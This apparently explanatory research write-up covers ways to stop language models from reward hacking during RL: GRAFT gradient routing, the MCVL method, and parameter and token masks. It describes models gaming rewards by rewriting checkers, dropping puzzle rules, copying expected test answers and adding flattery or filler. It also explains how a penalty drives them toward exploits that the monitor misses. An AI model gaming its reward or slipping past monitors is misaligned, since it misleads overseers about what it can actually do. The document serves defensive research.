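1. The model answers prompts with both sets switched on, and each response receives its ordinary proxy reward.
2. A monitor flags responses in which it detects an exploit.
3. Unflagged responses update both sets. Flagged responses update only the forget set, with their gradients doubled.
4. In a separate "anchor" environment where the model can't exploit the reward, it trains with only the retain set switched on. This helps the retain set work without the other.
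5. After training, the developers delete the forget set.

The monitor doesn't change the reward, because a penalty would leave undetected exploits with a higher reward than detected ones. If both kinds originally receive a reward of 1 and a penalty cuts the detected kind to 0, training favours the kind the monitor misses. Under GRAFT, both still receive 1, so switching to an exploit that evades the monitor doesn't increase the model's reward.

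Doubling the gradients serves the same purpose. A flagged response changes the model through only one set of neurons, while an unflagged response changes it through two. Without the doubling, flagged responses would have about half as much effect on the model's behaviour, which would act like a mild penalty.

GRAFT also changes how GRPO rates the responses in a group. Suppose a group contains two flagged exploits and an honest solution, all with a reward of 1, and a failure with a reward of 0. GRPO would ordinarily subtract the group average of 0.75, rating the honest solution +0.25 and the failure −0.75 before dividing by the standard deviation. The retain set is trained only on those two responses, so the penalty for the failure would outweigh the reinforcement of the honest solution. GRAFT instead subtracts the average of the unflagged responses, 0.5, so the ratings become +0.5 and −0.5.

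### Results on Qwen3-8B

The experiment used the Countdown-Code environment with a monitor designed to detect only one exploit, replacing the checker with one that always passes. The monitor caught every response that did this, but a model could still remove the rule about how to use the numbers or substitute an easier puzzle without being detected. The anchor environment was a set of ordinary programming problems.

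As in the original study, they first trained the model on demonstrations that included a few exploits. The table shows how often each version then exploited the reward in any way.

| Training method | Exploitation rate | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.7% | – |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | More than half | 3 |
| Penalty for the detectable exploit | About 26% | 3 |
| Both sets trained on every response, then one deleted | About 22% | 3 |
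| GRAFT | 1.6% | 8 |
| GRAFT without the anchor environment | 0.4% | 3 |

The penalty eliminated the detectable exploit, but the model learned to remove the rule instead, an exploit that had appeared in only 1.6% of the starting model's responses. Changing the size of the penalty did not change this pattern. Total exploitation was still lower than with ordinary reinforcement learning, so the penalty prevented some exploitation as well as shifting some to another form. But the model exploited its reward more than five times as often as it had before reinforcement learning.

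A developer could easily have missed this. The researchers ranked the trained models by proxy reward minus twice the rate of detected exploits, both of which a developer with this monitor could see. The highest-ranked model outside the GRAFT group had been trained with the penalty. It appeared free of exploits but used them in 28% of its responses.

With GRAFT, the model used the detectable exploit in up to 38% of responses while both parameter sets were active. Deleting the forget set reduced every kind of exploitation to nearly zero. The undetectable exploits never became common during training, so there is no sign that exploitation moved to another known form.

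GRAFT also improved the model's ability to solve the puzzles honestly. The researchers measured this in a version of the environment without the editable files, where exploitation is impossible. They report a gain of roughly 16 percentage points over the starting model, although the average scores in the paper's appendix are 60.2% and 79.2%, a difference of 19 points. Training only in the anchor environment improved the score slightly, so most of the gain must have come from training on the puzzles.

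The version without routing solved the puzzles about as well as GRAFT did. It had the same two sets of neurons, and one was also deleted after training, but its exploitation rate stayed at about 22%. Deleting parameters therefore removes the unwanted behaviour only if that behaviour is concentrated in them.

Deleting the forget set also reduced exploits that the model had not used in training. On a modified version of the LeetCode problems, the model with both sets exploited the tests in 39.6% of its responses, mostly by copying the expected answers into its program. Deleting the forget set lowered this to 9.9%, slightly below the starting model's 11.5%. In four of five set-ups with less familiar prompts, however, exploitation barely rose above the starting model's rate even before deletion, and deleting the set lowered task scores by 3 to 7 points.

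Inoculation prompting worked as well as GRAFT when the researchers made exploitation possible on only half of the puzzles. Inoculation prompting means instructing the model to use the exploit during training, then leaving out that instruction afterwards.

### Smaller environments and a larger model

The researchers also tested GRAFT in six simple environments using SmolLM2-135M, a 135-million-parameter model. The tasks included sorting numbers and answering short factual questions. The exploits included repetition, flattery and filler words that earned extra reward, and each task's monitor detected only some forms of exploitation. Penalizing or discarding flagged responses produced a model that almost exclusively used exploits the monitor could not detect. GRAFT reduced exploitation more than any other method tested and still improved on the starting model's task scores.

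In these experiments, the monitor still influenced part of the reward. Instead of using a separate anchor environment, the researchers trained the retain set on some responses from the same task, with a penalty for exploits the monitor flagged. Without this training, task performance fell nearly to zero in two environments and below the starting model's level in a third. On the Qwen3-8B puzzles, however, leaving out the anchor training made no significant difference.

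They then made the monitor less reliable, so that it flagged a random 50%, 25% or 10% of the detectable exploits. At every level, models trained with GRAFT had lower exploitation rates than models trained with the penalty, but they often learned the task less well. This may be partly because unflagged responses update both sets of neurons, so some useful learning is lost when developers delete one set.

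GRAFT can also fail when an exploit replaces honest attempts. In a harder version of the sorting task, the model learned to copy the unsorted list every time. Since it no longer produced honest answers, training had none to reinforce. A penalty did slightly better here because it reduced the reward for copying, which strengthened the incentive to sort.

In a larger experiment, the researchers used supervised training on Qwen3-32B with records of other models carrying out multi-step programming tasks. Half of the records contained exploits. The researchers labelled a random 20% of the exploits and routed those records to the forget set. They then tested each method on 99 new tasks, with one training run per method.

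When a prompt explicitly asked for exploits, the GRAFT model produced none. The untrained model and a model trained on data with all exploits filtered out each produced them about 30% of the time, and the version without routing did so about 80% of the time. GRAFT solved about as many tasks correctly as the filtered-data model. The researchers point out that refusing to look for exploits when a user asks for them may not be desirable, but the test shows that deletion can greatly weaken exploitation.

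Without that prompt, the results were less clear. Almost every method exploited fewer than about 5% of the tasks, and the version without routing solved more tasks correctly than GRAFT. The supervised experiment also can't show whether a model would switch to undetected exploits, because the training records stayed the same.

### Why undetected exploits might disappear too

Undetected exploits still earn a reward under GRAFT and still update the retain set. The researchers suggest three reasons why that set might nevertheless learn little from them:

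- **The model has less reason to explore.** If it already earns the full reward through a detectable exploit, switching to an undetectable one brings no advantage.
- **The updates are smaller.** The forget set may make exploitation in general more likely. An undetected exploit is then already probable when both sets are switched on, so training on it changes the parameters less.
- **The forget set absorbs the learning.** Once it contains features related to exploitation, further training may strengthen those features instead of creating new ones in the retain set. This is the effect that Cloud and colleagues called absorption.

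The Qwen3-8B results fit the exploration explanation, since the undetectable exploits never spread. But exploration can't explain the supervised results, where the model did not choose its training examples, or the results in the small environments where undetectable exploits continued to appear. The researchers describe their evidence for the other two explanations as limited.

This uncertainty makes it hard to predict whether GRAFT would work on a larger scale. The monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments were simple programs, while developers might use AI judges with less obvious blind spots. The researchers also chose environments where penalties were known to fail, so the results don't show how often penalties fail in practice. The reinforcement learning models had at most 8 billion parameters and gave a single response to each prompt. In the supervised experiment, the labelled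 exploits were a random sample, whereas a real monitor would probably miss some kinds of exploit more often than others.

### Deciding whether to learn from an experience

Another approach is to prevent the model from learning from a bad example at all. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, introduced a method called MCVL, which predicts what an agent would learn from an experience before allowing it to do so. The agent begins with a set of experiences that contain no exploits and uses them to learn what reward to expect. After that, MCVL works as follows:

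1. When the agent receives a reward that differs enough from what it expected, make two copies of the agent.
2. Train both copies for the same number of steps, but include the new experience in only one copy's training data.
3. Score the behaviour of both copies using the original agent's current estimate of value, which stays frozen during the comparison.
4. Let the agent learn from the experience only if the copy that included it scores at least as well as the other.

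The estimated value of a course of action is the sum of the predicted rewards for the next n steps, plus a prediction of everything that follows:

Ĝ = Σₜ γᵗ R̂(sₜ, aₜ) + γⁿ Q̂(sₙ, aₙ)

The sum runs from t = 0 to n − 1. sₜ and aₜ are the situation and action at step t, R̂ is the predicted reward, Q̂ is the predicted total reward from step n onwards, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

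If this estimate is always within ε of the true value, MCVL will reject any experience that would lower the true value by more than 2ε. Suppose ε is 3 and learning from an experience would lower the true value from 50 to 40. The copy that learned from it scores at most 43 and the other at least 47, so MCVL rejects the experience. If the true value would fall only to 46, the scores could be 49 and 47, and MCVL might accept it. By the same argument, MCVL never rejects an experience that would raise the true value by more than 2ε.

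Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each. Ordinary training led to reward hacking, while MCVL performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. Training with MCVL took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long on the robot tasks. In one grid world, discarding the rejected experiences worked better than replacing their rewards with large penalties.

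Much of the protection comes from initial training on exploit-free experiences. In the grid world where the researchers varied this training, MCVL with no initial training hacked its reward as much as the ordinary agent did. When they froze the initial reward predictions and skipped the comparison, the agent still matched one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The comparison mattered in the other two, where the initial predictions contained errors.

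MCVL would fail if the agent already valued an exploit before the comparison began. A language model trained on demonstrations that contain exploits, as in Countdown-Code, might have this problem. Opryshko and colleagues did not test the method on language models, where training two copies for every surprising response could take a lot of compute.

### The information a mask lacks

GRAFT and MCVL both use information about which examples are bad, which GRAFT gets from a monitor and MCVL gets from value estimates based on exploit-free data. An ordinary parameter mask is chosen without such information. If an honest solution has the gradient g_h and an exploit has the gradient g_x, a fixed mask m reduces them to m ⊙ g_h and m ⊙ g_x. This slows the exploit more than the honest solution only if the exploit happens to depend more on the frozen parameters. Shrinking the set of reachable policies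 can't make the worst reachable policy worse, but a mask chosen without information about exploits isn't especially likely to exclude them.

The same applies to token masks based on the model's confidence or uncertainty, since neither measure shows whether the reward for a token is correct.

The information can come from a steering vector, a direction in a model's internal signals associated with some behaviour, instead of a label for each example. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes an experiment that used a steering vector to set the starting values of two adapters, aiming for exploits to update mainly one of them. This suppressed about 63% of the exploitation, compared with nearly all of it in earlier experiments with labelled examples.

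Labels can also fail if they cover too little of the unwanted behaviour. In one of GRAFT's small environments, the model earned extra reward by adding filler words to sums. When the researchers reversed which words the monitor could detect, the GRAFT model exploited the reward about 60% of the time, even after they had deleted the forget set.
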